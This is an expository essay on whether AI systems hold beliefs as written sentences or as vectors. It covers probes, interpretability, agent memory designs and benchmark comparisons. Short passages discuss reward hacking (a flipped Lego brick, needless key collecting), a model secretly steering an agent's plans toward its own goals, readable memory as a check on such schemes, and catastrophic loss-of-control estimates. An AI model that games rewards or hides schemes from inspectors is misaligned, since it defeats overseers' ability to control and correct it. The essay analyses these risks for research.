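# Beliefs as vectors and beliefs as sentences in AI systems

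## What is a belief in an AI system, and where can it be kept?

A belief is a state in which a system takes something to be true, and which guides what the system infers, says or does. Many researchers now attribute beliefs in this sense to AI systems, with varying caution. An AI system can hold its beliefs as written sentences in a file that it consults, as lists of numbers inside a neural network, or in forms between the two. The form affects what a belief can contain and who can inspect it. Most research on the subject concerns large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and AI agents, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next.

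Every belief is a belief in a proposition, which is true or false regardless of the words used to express it. "The bridge is shut" and "Le pont est fermé" express the same proposition in English and French. Belief also comes in degrees, called credences, which are given as probabilities between 0 and 1. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) gives the example of a credence of 0.25 that it will rain today.

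Suppose an AI agent plans deliveries for a haulage firm. In January it reads a council notice and writes in its notes, "The Arnfield bridge will probably close in March." The proposition is that the bridge will close in the coming March. The same words written a year later would express a different proposition. "Probably" conveys a credence but doesn't specify whether it is 0.6 or 0.9, so we will assume it is 0.8.

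### From words to numbers

A language model computes with vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers, rather than directly with sentences. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "Arnfield" might become "Arn" and "field". Each token then gets an embedding, a vector that represents it. Other systems use embeddings to represent people, places or whole passages. The embeddings pass through many layers. Each layer moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, then puts every vector through a small neural network. If a sentence names a bridge and then says it will close, the vector at "close" comes to reflect which bridge is meant. The vector that the model computes at one layer and one position is called an activation. The model uses the activation at the last layer and the last position to compute a probability for every possible next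 token. In an example from *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2025), the text is "New Orleans is in", and a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one.

The weights are the numbers that determine what each layer does to the vectors passing through it. Training sets them through many small adjustments that raise the probability the model gives to the actual next token in a passage. After training, they stay fixed in ordinary use.

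The belief about the bridge is eight words long when written as a sentence. Inside the network, it might be an activation such as (0.12, −1.87, 0.40, …), with thousands more entries, and no single entry has to represent the bridge or March. These numbers are made up, but real activations are just as hard to read.

### Text, activations and weights

A system can therefore keep a belief in text, in activations or in weights. The line in the agent's notes is a text belief, a belief stored as a sentence that the system reads back when it acts. A note that the agent never opens is not a belief, because it doesn't guide what the agent does. When the agent opens the file, say to plan a route for 12 March, the network computes activations from the note, and the belief is also in those activations while the computation lasts. If the firm had trained the model on a year of council notices, the closure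 might also have been stored in the weights, so that the agent could answer a question about the bridge without the note.

Philosophers make a similar distinction between mental states. Someone asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France, and this belief is called dispositional because it is inactive but available for use. A judgement that is currently active is called occurrent. Chalmers suggests that, roughly, a neural network's weights encode dispositional attitudes and its activations encode occurrent ones.

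How long a belief lasts also depends on where it is kept. A standard model starts each new conversation in the same state, as Herrmann and Levinstein point out, so it loses whatever it picked up from the previous prompt. Unless someone retrains the model, news about the bridge lasts only if it is stored outside the network.

### When an internal state deserves the name

An activation in an AI system can carry information about something without being a belief about it. In *Peter Hase on LLM Beliefs and Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, the AI researcher Peter Hase told his interviewer, Filan, about an example from a paper he wrote with the philosopher Thomas Hofweber and others. A wolf's tracks in the snow carry information about the wolf, but the snow doesn't know anything. Similarly, an activation computed from the council notice will almost certainly carry information about the bridge, but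 something more must be true of it for it to count as a belief.

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling a model's internal state a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree, and the better it meets them, the more helpful it is to call it a belief. The state they have in mind is an internal tag for truth, or for some level of confidence, that the model attaches to a claim and uses when it produces text. Researchers usually look for such a tag with a probe, a small separate model that takes only the activations as input and learns to distinguish true sentences from false ones.

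The accuracy condition requires the decoded states to be mostly right on matters where the model ought to be right. Measuring this for credences requires a scoring rule, such as the Brier score. In the form that Herrmann and Levinstein give, a credence of *x* scores 1 − (1 − *x*)² if the proposition turns out true and 1 − *x*² if it turns out false. A forecaster whose real credence is *p* expects to score *p*(1 − (1 − *x*)²) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *x*²), which is highest when *x* = *p*, so the forecaster does best in expectation by reporting that real credence. A credence of 0.8 in the closure would score 0.96 if the bridge closes and 0.36 if it stays open. Nobody can know the score before the end of March, and for this reason Herrmann and Levinstein exclude future events from the test set. Researchers therefore have to test the probe on settled facts and then trust what it reports about the bridge.

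That trust can be misplaced. In earlier work, the same two authors re-examined probes that had scored over 80% on common facts. Accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes had evidently relied on something that coincided with truth in the original sentences.

Coherence can be checked without knowing the correct answer, so it is better suited to forecasts. If the agent's credence that the bridge will close in March is 0.8, its credence that the bridge will not close in March should be 0.2, and its credence that it will close in March or April should be at least 0.8. Replacing "close" with "shut" should not change these credences. But too many other things are also coherent. For example, a tag for "most Westerners believe this" could pass much the same tests as a tag for truth.

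Uniformity requires that one decoding method work across subjects, for cities and numbers as well as bridges. This matters a good deal here because the forecast lies outside anything on which we could check the probe. The evidence is mildly discouraging. Herrmann and Levinstein cite work by Marks and Tegmark in which the direction that marks truth seemed to differ even between positive and negated statements about cities. But Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as a partly pragmatic requirement. A model might track the truth in a piecemeal way that present tools cannot detect.

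The last standard, use, is about how the state affects what the system does. Suppose an engineer finds the activation that seems to encode the bridge's closure and changes it mid-computation to encode the opposite. If the agent now sends lorries over the bridge in March, where before it sent them by another road, the state was functioning as a belief. Marks and Tegmark ran a simpler test of this kind. They altered activations thought to encode truth while a model judged statements such as "Paris is in France", and measured the probabilities of "True" and "False". Harder cases are unclear because behaviour also depends on goals. An honest agent and a deceitful one both do better with true beliefs, but they act on them in quite different ways.

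So for the bridge, accuracy and uniformity mostly test the instrument, while coherence and use can test the state. Herrmann and Levinstein do not settle whether any state in a current model meets all four criteria.

### Propositional interpretability

The four standards apply to one candidate state at a time. Chalmers proposes a broader project, propositional interpretability, which explains what a network does by describing its states as attitudes to propositions. He argues that identifying the active concepts is not enough. If the concepts *bridge*, *close* and *March* are all active in the delivery agent, anyone worried about safety needs to know whether it believes that the bridge will close, is supposing so for a contingency plan, or has the goal of getting the bridge closed.

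Chalmers's long-term aim is a "thought log", a running list of a system's attitudes. For the delivery agent, it might record the goal that a load arrive by noon, a judgement with credence 0.8 that the Arnfield bridge will be shut, and a further goal of taking the other road. Chalmers determines what a state is about by looking at what it correlates with in the world and what it goes on to cause. Existing tools supply only parts of the log. A probe finds only the propositions that a researcher thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary, find items that nobody anticipated, but these are mostly concepts rather than whole propositions. The reasoning that some models write out before they answer is already in sentences, but it often misrepresents the underlying process and leaves much out.

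Tsvetkov's *Can We Interpret Artificial Neural Networks As Having Beliefs and Desires?*, a draft still in progress, doubts that we can move so directly from network states to attitudes. She begins with propositions, arguing that if a probe can work out whether a proposition is true, the network has the necessary information, but that information may be scattered and the probe may be assembling it. The best evidence to the contrary comes from a study by Feng, Russell and Steinhardt. When a model reads "Bob lives in Peru" and "Alice lives in Laos", the same extra vector is added to the vectors for Bob and Peru as a sort of tag, and a different one is added to those for Alice and Laos. A probe can recover who lives where by matching tags. Tsvetkov replies that two vectors with a common tag are still two vectors, and that nothing in them stands for *lives in*. Similarly, a tag shared by "Arnfield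 bridge" and "March" would show that the two belong together, but not whether the bridge closes or opens then.

In her second objection, she grants the propositions and asks which attitude a given state is. Networks represent more features than they have neurons, so the directions that encode those features overlap, and one activation may partly align with several unrelated attitudes. Several directions can also correspond to one attitude. Researchers first found a single direction that governed whether a model refused a request, and later work found a cone of such directions. If states and attitudes correspond many to many, no one can identify an attitude simply by examining a state.

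The log could also be endless. Someone who believes that the bridge will close arguably also believes, dispositionally, that the bridge will close or the moon is made of cheese, and so on. Chalmers proposes logging only active attitudes, or only significant ones. Tsvetkov answers that logging only active attitudes would miss, for example, a stereotype in the weights that skews a model's output without becoming an active judgement. Tsvetkov adds that nobody has yet said what makes an attitude significant.

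How serious these objections are depends on what a proposition is required to be. Chalmers allows "generalized" attitudes, whose content may be more like a map than a sentence, so he does not require a sentence-like item inside the network. The complaint about tags is much weaker against this position, because a pair of tagged vectors that reliably keeps lorries off the bridge would do well by the standard of use. Tsvetkov objects that the generalized notion accomplishes nothing until someone states its conditions, but Herrmann and Levinstein's standards could supply some of them. The mapping problem is harder to set aside, because someone who has settled what a belief is may still be unable to tell which belief a given activation is.

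### Belief as a pattern in behaviour

An older tradition attributes beliefs on the basis of behaviour and does not require an inner item. In 1973 the philosopher Donald Davidson proposed to work out a person's beliefs, desires and meanings from behaviour alone, and Daniel Dennett later held that one may ascribe beliefs to any system, including animals and robots, if doing so explains what it does. On this view the delivery agent's belief is a pattern in its behaviour and need not be any particular vector. The agent routes lorries elsewhere in March, warns customers of delays, and answers "probably" when someone asks whether the bridge will close.

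In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that interpreting language models requires looking at behavior, because methods that examine a model's internals are too fragile for the job. They argue against representationalism, which they describe as the view that a belief is an inner state that carries information, has content that can be assessed, has causal effects and plays a certain role in the system. The failure of those probes under negation is the kind of fragility that would worry them.

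Behaviour can also be ambiguous evidence of belief. An agent that avoids the bridge may expect it to be closed, or may want to save the toll. Filan raised with Hase the case of a model that believes Paris is the capital of Italy and says "France" only to avoid a fuss. Hase's own method compares the probabilities a model gives to "yes" and "no", and assumes that the model understands the question and is trying to be honest. That honesty is in doubt in the cases that most concern safety researchers. Herrmann and Levinstein add that language models offer little behaviour to go on, since they cannot collect on a bet and do not plan far ahead. This last point is now dated, because an agent that has planned routes for months has produced plenty of behaviour to study. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026) takes up the question for increasingly agentic systems, whose trustworthiness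 seems to depend on what they believe and want. The two camps are also compatible in practice, since the standard of use already tests an inner state by its effect on behaviour.

### What a person can correct

If the council later calls off the works, anyone at the firm can open the agent's notes, compare the line about the bridge with the new notice, and delete it. The correction takes effect the next time the agent reads the file, if the agent relies on the file and has no other source for the belief. Nobody can do this with the vector (0.12, −1.87, 0.40, …), because a person needs an instrument to interpret it, and the instrument may be wrong.

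Beliefs stored in a model's weights are even harder to correct. Researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then generated advice to fly there for people who wanted to see the tower. Yet, as Chalmers notes, the prompt "Rome has a tower called" still did not produce the Eiffel Tower. It is also unclear where to make such an edit. Hase told Filan that he and his colleagues had compared the layer where a standard tracing method seemed to locate a fact with the layer where editing that fact worked best, and found no correlation. By contrast, a belief in the agent's notes can be changed by editing the line that states it.

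## How does an agent work when its beliefs are written sentences?

The delivery agent with its file of notes is a language agent, which is a language model inside an ordinary program that stores text for the model and carries out its decisions. The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe the usual design in an essay on the safety of such agents, written when GPT-4 was the state of the art. Files hold the agent's beliefs, desires, plans and observations as English sentences. The program determines which sentences the model receives and when, and what happens to its answers. Whether a sentence counts as a belief or a desire depends on how the program uses it.

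Programmers built agents with separate stores for beliefs, desires and intentions long before language models existed. The survey *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) reports that newer versions use a language model to update beliefs kept as text.

### From a notice to a route

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023 and populated with language agents. Each resident starts with a written backstory that gives its occupation, relationships and goals. The program adds whatever the resident observes to a "memory stream" of sentences. The stream soon becomes unwieldy, so the program prompts a language model to score memories for importance and select those relevant to the current situation. In a step called reflection, it also prompts the model for generalizations about the resident's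 values and relationships, which it adds to the stream. The model then writes a plan for the day and revises it as things happen. One resident, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election, and by evening the whole town was talking about his chances.

The delivery agent goes through much the same steps. In January it reads the council notice and writes its note that the Arnfield bridge will probably close in March. A week later a customer asks for a delivery by noon on 12 March. The program searches the notes, finds the sentence about the bridge, and pastes it into the model's input next to the order. The model reasons in text that the bridge is likely to be shut and that the valley road takes 40 minutes longer. (Some models can do part of this reasoning in vectors.) The model then plans an early start by the valley road, and the program books the lorry.

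Even when a modern model could read the whole file of notes, searching it takes less compute and can produce better answers. *MoM* (2026) compares the two approaches on LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about long chat histories. A system that retrieved about 3,000 tokens per question scored 52.6, while a model given the full history of about 106,000 tokens scored 27.0. The full history fitted into the model's input, so the model failed to use answers it had been given.

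Most systems retrieve notes by converting the request and each note into embeddings and fetching the notes whose vectors are closest, so even an agent with text beliefs usually depends on vectors to find them. A note can closely match the customer's request and still be useless, such as one about a closure of the same bridge three years ago. *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) tests whether each candidate memory improves the answer and keeps only those that reliably do. This method selected substantially fewer bad memories, though on the paper's own benchmark.

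### When new evidence contradicts a note

In February the council announces in a second notice that the contractor has withdrawn and the works will wait until September. The agent can add a sentence and leave the old one in place, as the Smallville agents do with their observations, and rely on the model to use the newer note when it sees both. Or it can rewrite its beliefs. In *ABBEL* (2025), the model receives its current belief state, its last action and the feedback from the environment, and writes a new belief state that includes the important new information. A separate call to the model then chooses an action based on that text. *PABU* (2026) likewise replaces the growing history with a compact written belief. The delivery agent's new note might read, "The Arnfield bridge will probably stay open in March, because the council has postponed the works to September."

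Both methods can go wrong. If the agent only adds sentences, a later search may return the January note without the February one, and the lorry will take the valley road unnecessarily. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) uses the term "memorization hallucination" for cases like this, in which an agent trusts its memory without checking it. If the agent rewrites its beliefs, it loses whatever the new version leaves out. Conclusions drawn from an old belief can also remain after that belief is corrected. Suppose the agent also wrote in January, "Allow an extra 40 minutes for Upper Arnfield in March." Correcting the line about the bridge doesn't change this one, because nothing in a plain text file records that one sentence depended on the other.

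The word "probably" also doesn't show how large the change in credence should be. The agent's credence in the closure was 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. Suppose the second notice is 40 times as likely to appear if the bridge will stay open in March as if it will close. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating credences, then divides the odds of closure by 40. This makes them 10 to 1 against, a credence of about 0.09. A language agent's design doesn't make the model do this calculation. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that agents which read their history as text generally fail to behave as if they had done it. The agent may also act differently on two wordings of the same evidence, even though both should lead to the same credence.

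### Bayes' rule over English sentences

To explain how people learn a concept from a few examples, Ellis (2023), in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, built a model that does compute the sum. In one of his tasks, the Number Game, people see some members of a hidden set of numbers between 1 and 100 and rate how likely other numbers are to belong to it.

Ellis's model begins by showing the examples to a language model, which proposes up to about 100 descriptions of the set in English. A language model then translates each description into a short Python program, and running the program on the numbers from 1 to 100 gives the members of the set. Finally, Bayes' rule weighs the descriptions:

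p(C | X₁, …, X_K) ∝ p(C) × p(X₁ | C) × … × p(X_K | C)

Here C is a sentence, X₁ to X_K are the examples, and p(C) is the prior, the agent's credence in C before it sees any examples. If the examples are random draws from the set, each has a probability of 1 divided by the size of the set.

An agent sees the examples 16, 8, 2 and 64 and compares two candidate sentences. "Powers of two from 2 to 64" describes a set of 6 numbers, and "even numbers" a set of 50. Both fit all four examples, but the examples would be a remarkable coincidence if the set were all the even numbers. The likelihood ratio is (50/6)⁴, or about 4,820 to 1 in favour of powers of two. If "even numbers" starts out favoured 10 to 1 because it is a simpler idea, the final odds are still about 480 to 1 for powers of two. After the number 16 alone, "even numbers" would still be slightly ahead, at 1.2 to 1.

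The same arithmetic lets later examples overturn the model's leading hypothesis. Ellis assumes a small probability, ε, that an example is a stray from anywhere between 1 and 100. Without this allowance, a fifth example of 24 would rule out "powers of two". With ε at 0.05, a value chosen here for illustration, the odds after four examples favor "powers of two" over "even numbers" by about 440 to 1, and 24 cuts them to about 11 to 1. A second stray, such as 38, would put "even numbers" ahead by about 3.5 to 1.

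The model predicts whether a new number belongs by adding up the weights of all the sentences whose sets contain it. With only two sentences, the model would give 24 almost no chance after the original four examples, but people still find it plausible. Ellis therefore needed many sentences and a prior fitted to human ratings. He turned each sentence into an embedding, a vector of 384 numbers, and used the ratings to learn how plausible each embedding should be. Every hypothesis in this model is a sentence, but vectors help determine how much weight each one gets.

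With 50 to 100 proposals, the model closely matched the average ratings of the eight people in the Number Game data. The fit was much worse when Ellis had it write its hypotheses in Python instead of English. A larger test used data from 1,596 people who had learned 112 concepts, such as "the largest blue shape", from batches of coloured shapes. The model explained 81% of the variance in their answers, far more than GPT-4 did on its own, and its accuracy was within 3% of theirs. These results are from 2023 and used the language models of that time. Ellis did not solve the problem that English is ambiguous, but avoided it by treating each sentence as meaning whatever its Python translation meant.

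### Written beliefs in a forecasting agent

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes an agent that searches the web to answer questions about real events. The agent's belief is a short text record containing a probability, a level of confidence, the evidence for and against, and the questions still open. The agent rewrites this record as it searches.

One question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one run, the agent started with a probability of 0.50 and lowered it to 0.05 after finding that attempts to rename places usually fail. It raised the probability to 0.65 when it learned of President Trump's executive order and saw that Google Maps had changed its label, then kept it there through seven steps of inconclusive searching. It finally submitted 0.28, reasoning that the site used static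 map images, which take years to update. The site did not make the change in time. A reader can follow each step, but the last drop came without any new search result. The agent had already seen signs that the maps were static, but it only put them together and counted them as evidence at the end, so its written belief lagged behind what it had read for several steps.

Murphy tested the effect of keeping a written belief on 400 forecasting questions. The test used the Brier Index, on which a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one that always answers 0.5 scores 50. Keeping a written belief raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by 3.0 points, from 70.2, and Gemini 3 Flash's by 2.0. GPT-5.4's score did not improve, and Murphy does not know why.

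He also tried to reintroduce Bayes' rule. A model rated from 0 to 10 how typical each piece of evidence would be if the answer were yes, and again if it were no, and a formula turned the ratings into odds. On 80 questions, the best version of this method scored 65.7, compared with 70.4 when the model simply rewrote its own probability. Ellis could calculate exact likelihoods by counting the members of a set. Nobody can count how many councils postpone works and then carry them out on time anyway, so the agent would have to guess the likelihoods for the bridge, and Murphy's result suggests that the harm from guessing can outweigh the benefit of using the rule.

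### The argument that text beliefs are safer

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents are easier to understand than other AI systems and easier to keep to their intended goals. An inspector can read the agent's beliefs, goals and plans. The network that produces the plans remains opaque, but we explain people's actions by their reasons even though their neurons are opaque too. However, the inspector can't read the beliefs in the model's weights unless someone finds a way to put all of them into a document.

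In reinforcement learning, engineers train a system by rewarding it, but the rewards often don't match the goal they had in mind. In one experiment, researchers wanted an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, so they rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The agent learned to flip the brick over instead. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys where keys were scarce, kept collecting keys it didn't need when they were plentiful. A language agent gets its goal in words, such as "Put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos", and the model has enough common sense to rule out flipping the brick.

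Joseph Carlsmith's estimates imply a chance of about 10% that, if anyone develops artificial general intelligence, people will lose control of it with catastrophic results. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini calculate that language agents might reduce this chance to 0.05%, or to 1.9% on more modest assumptions. These figures illustrate how strong they think the argument is and are not measurements.

One worry is that the underlying model might develop goals of its own and write plans that secretly serve them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that the model doesn't know its answers control an agent. They add that its weights stay fixed, so it would have to keep any long-term scheme in the agent's memory, where people could read it. The first claim is now harder to defend. *ABBEL*'s update prompt, for example, gives the model "your last action" and the environment's response, which is strong evidence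 that it is acting. The argument about memory is stronger, provided that the agent has no other lasting store and would describe its scheme in plain words.

### Does a stored sentence mean what it says?

One critic of the essay objected that the English sentences in an agent's files need not have their usual meaning for the agent. He imagined altering BabyAGI, an early language agent, so that it stores the opposite of each task and reverses it when reading the task list. The file would then contain "Do not write a poem about existential risk", and the agent would write the poem. Similarly, a delivery agent could store "The bridge will stay open" but act as if the bridge will close, sending every lorry by the valley road.

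The philosophers concede the example and defend a weaker claim. They say that any particular agent's architecture fixes how its stored text works, so a person who knows the architecture can translate the stored sentences into the agent's beliefs and plans. For the altered BabyAGI, that means negating every sentence. A person can work this out because the reversal happens in ordinary code. But most of the processing of a retrieved sentence happens inside the model, and if the model had learned a strange way of reading sentences, it would be hidden in the weights.

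An agent may also ignore the content of a sentence, which leaves nothing to translate. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, tested this on four designs of agent that learn from experience. Such agents can keep raw records of past attempts, short lessons drawn from them, or both. The researchers altered the stored text to see whether performance changed. When they emptied the raw records or swapped in records of unrelated tasks, scores fell sharply on most tasks. When they garbled the lessons or replaced them with symbols such as "%$#&", scores often barely changed.

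One of the designs, ReasoningBank, stores only lessons. Removing them made the agent worse at all four kinds of web task tested, but replacing them with meaningless symbols did little harm. The agent seems to have benefited from having some text there, whatever it said. Such a sentence fails Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use, and no translation can recover a belief from it, because gibberish works about as well.

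Zhao and colleagues give several causes. Many lessons were too vague to guide anything, the current task influenced the models far more than the lessons did, and the models could answer some questions from their training. The lessons were also general advice, whereas a note about the Arnfield bridge gives a specific fact the model could not otherwise know, so it is more likely to affect what the agent does. The haulage firm can check whether the note affects the route in a minute by changing "close" to "stay open" in the file and asking for the route again.

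### Text memory against vector memory

Readable notes would be less attractive if they made agents perform much worse. Several recent systems store memories as vectors and insert them into the model's input in place of word embeddings. *ElasticMem* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) makes the most careful comparison. It gives the same base model, Qwen2.5-7B, the same memories as either text or vectors, with equal numbers of training examples, training updates and retrieved memories. It tests both versions on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, and ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a simulated home, such as heating an apple and putting it on a countertop.

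| Form of memory and training | LoCoMo accuracy | ALFWorld success |
|---|---|---|
| Text, trained on example answers | 59.9% | 38.0% |
| Text, trained by reward | 65.0% | 42.0% |
| Text, trained by reward, more trainable weights | 68.2% | 44.9% |
| Vectors inserted directly, trained by reward | 73.9% | 46.0% |
| Vectors with a learned mapping, trained by reward | 84.1% | 52.9% |

The full vector system beat the best text version by 16 points on LoCoMo and 8 on ALFWorld. Much of that lead came from the learned mapping, which adapts the stored vectors to the form the model expects as input. Without it, the lead on ALFWorld fell to about 1 point. Feng and colleagues, who designed the vector system, acknowledge that the comparison doesn't isolate every difference between the two kinds of memory. The best text agents in this comparison also learned from rewards, so they don't avoid the problem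 of badly chosen rewards in the way Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini hoped.

The vector system also used fewer tokens. In a wider comparison, it used an average of 443 per question, while seven text systems used between 1,157 and 16,985. On ALFWorld it used about 9,000, and the text systems used 9,900 to 130,000. Its accuracy on the questions was 83%, and no text system exceeded 43%, but this gap is little evidence that vectors are a better form of memory, because the researchers had trained the vector systems on these tasks and used the text systems as they were.

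*Memorilla* (Fallahpour, Idehpour and colleagues, 2026) compresses a whole collection of documents into 16 vectors for each question. On FactKG, a test of checking claims against a knowledge base, this system scored 84.3%, while the same language model given all the documents as text scored 80.4%. With 512 documents, the vector system answered in 0.74 seconds instead of 19.9. Text worked better on PubMedQA, where the evidence is only four short abstracts. Most of the text methods scored 67% or more there, and the vector system scored 59%. Here, too, the vector system had trained on examples from the benchmarks, while the language model reading the text had not.

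On NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories, the vectors did better on questions beginning with "why" and "how", by 5 and 7 points, and text retrieval did better on "who" and "which", by about 3 points each. Fallahpour and colleagues suggest that compression keeps the overall structure of a story and loses exact names, though they note that the types of question also differ in other ways. If they are right, a vector memory of the council notice might keep the fact that roadworks will disrupt deliveries in spring but lose "Arnfield" and "March", which the agent needs to plan a route.

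Their system also raised an agent's win rate in TextWorld, a text game of exploring rooms, from 18.6% to 24.2%. But the agent received the vectors in addition to its full history as text, so the result supports using both. Performance also depends on how well an agent manages its memory. *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) describes a system that learns to manage its memory. In one ALFWorld test it scored 67.9%, the highest of ten memory systems, including a vector-based one.

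A vector memory could also be made readable. *NextMem* (2026) aims to compress memories into vectors that a decoder can accurately turn back into the original text. The haulage firm could then read what such an agent had stored about the bridge. To correct it, though, someone would have to encode a new sentence and trust that the agent would interpret the resulting vectors in the same way.

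## How does a vector hold a belief, and what does it keep that a sentence drops?

To correct a belief stored as a vector, an engineer first has to find it among thousands of numbers. The belief usually corresponds to a direction, which is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across many of those numbers. If the delivery agent's model has a direction for "the bridge is shut", an activation far along it strongly encodes the closure, and one pointing the opposite way encodes an open bridge.

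### Directions and linear probes

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models encode concepts as directions, but researchers have meant different things by it. Some point to word embeddings, where subtracting the vector for "queen" from the vector for "king" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man", so the difference is a direction for sex. Others call a concept linear if a simple formula can read it from an activation, or if adding a fixed vector to the activation changes that concept in the output without changing others. Veitch (2023), in *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, argued that these definitions coincide if we measure angles so that concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular. The ordinary way of measuring angles generally doesn't make such concepts perpendicular, so the best direction for reading a concept may differ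 from the best one for changing it.

A linear probe is the simple formula for reading. It multiplies each entry of the activation *h* by a learned weight, adds up the results and a constant *b*, and turns the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Suppose an activation has only three entries, *h* = (2, 1, −1), and the probe has weights *w* = (0.5, 1, 0.2) and constant *b* = −0.4. The total is 1 + 1 − 0.2 − 0.4 = 1.4, which gives a probability of about 0.80. A real probe does the same calculation with thousands of entries, using weights that researchers have fitted on activations with known answers. The 0.80 is the probe's estimate, and it is the model's own credence only if the model's later layers use the same quantity, which is why Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use matters.

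### More features than dimensions

Activations commonly have 4,096 dimensions, which leaves room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another. A language model has to represent far more things than that, and it can if the directions need only be nearly perpendicular. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√4,096, or 1/64, where 1 would mean they were identical. Researchers use the term superposition for representing more things than there are dimensions in this way.

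Overlapping directions interfere with each other. A probe for "the bridge is shut" also picks up about 1/64 of every other active feature, with either a positive or a negative sign. With 20 other features active, the combined error is typically √20/64, or 7% of a full-strength feature, which does little harm. With 1,000 active, it is 49%, and the probe could easily give a positive reading when the activation doesn't encode a closure. So superposition works well when only a few features are active at once, and sparse autoencoders depend on the same sparsity to separate the overlapping directions.

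### A credence that changes daily

An activation can encode a degree of belief because it can lie any distance along a direction. Suppose the valley road is either blocked or clear, and has a 0.9 probability of staying the same from one day to the next. Each day a roadside camera reports "blocked" or "clear" and is right 80% of the time. The agent begins with a credence of 0.5 that the road is blocked.

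The camera reports "blocked", and the credence rises to 0.80. By the next morning the road may have changed, so the credence falls to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. A second report of "blocked" raises it to (0.74 × 0.8) / (0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2) = 0.92. An agent that stores its beliefs in ordinary English would probably write "The valley road is probably blocked" at all three points.

The lost difference can change what the agent does. On the third morning, the correct credence that the road is blocked is 0.84. If the camera now reports "clear", the credence falls to 0.56, so the road is still more likely blocked than not. An agent that had kept only the word "probably", and took it to mean 0.74, would lower its credence to 0.42 and might send the lorry.

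A sentence can include the credence that the word "blocked" leaves out, as in "blocked, credence 0.92", but this becomes less convenient with more possibilities. A belief spread over 40 possible states of the road network takes 39 numbers, since the probabilities sum to 1 and the last follows from the others. A program can read such a list easily, but a dispatcher probably wouldn't read it.

### Belief states inside transformers

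The calculation for the road has a general form. Put the credences in a row, η, and make a table T⁽ˣ⁾ for each possible report *x*. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the probability that, starting in state *i*, the source produces *x* and moves to state *j*. The new belief is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, adds up the entries, so that dividing by the result makes the credences sum to 1. For a report of "blocked", the rows of the table are (0.72, 0.08) and (0.02, 0.18). Starting from (0.5, 0.5), the formula gives (0.74, 0.26), which takes in the first report and the night that follows it.

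A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, is trained only to predict the next token, so it might not keep information that matters only for later tokens. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of such information. A source produces 0, then 1, then a random 0 or 1, and repeats. Someone who joins partway through and sees "01" knows that the random digit comes next. Someone who sees "10" cannot tell whether a 0 or a 1 comes next. Both should give 0 and 1 equal chances, but they hold different beliefs about where the source is in its cycle, so they should make different predictions about later digits.

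To find out what transformers keep, the researchers trained small ones on strings from sources whose hidden states they had designed. One source had three hidden states, so every possible belief about its current state is a point in a triangle, with each corner standing for certainty about one state. The correct beliefs, one for each string, form a fractal in that triangle. Using linear regression, the researchers found a plane in the model's 64-dimensional activations on which the same fractal appeared. When they shuffled the beliefs among the strings, the fractal disappeared.

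A second source had 36 distinct belief states, many of which led to the same next-token prediction. Distances between the correct beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in distances between the beliefs read from the activations, while distances between next-token predictions accounted for only 31%. So these networks kept more information than they needed to predict the next token. But the whole pattern appeared only when the researchers combined activations from all the layers.

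Those networks were each trained on a single source. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six ordinary open language models 20,000-letter strings, in the form "F Q V F Q", from 40 hidden sources, without any further training. Linear probes recovered the correct belief states from the activations with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99, where 1 is perfect. When the researchers changed the activations to encode a different belief, the models' predictions moved towards those the new belief implied. Inserting a random belief had no such effect.

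This is good evidence that activations in working language models carry graded beliefs and that the models use them. Balcells and colleagues add several cautions. They chose sources that the models could already predict well. Linear regression can find structure that a network doesn't encode, especially when the target has few dimensions. For most families of source, the probes scored surprisingly well even on strings with almost no history to track. The inserted beliefs may have worked only through the part that determines the next-letter prediction, and it is unresolved whether the rest affects later predictions.

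### A space of concepts

In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) studied beliefs about ordinary text by giving Llama-3.1-8B short stories. After each sentence, they asked the model to rate from 0 to 10 how happy, sad, angry, surprising, fearful or disgusting the story was. They scored each emotion by averaging the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, and dividing by 10. In one story, the happiness score dropped when the hero fell into a hole and recovered when he rescued the creatures trapped there.

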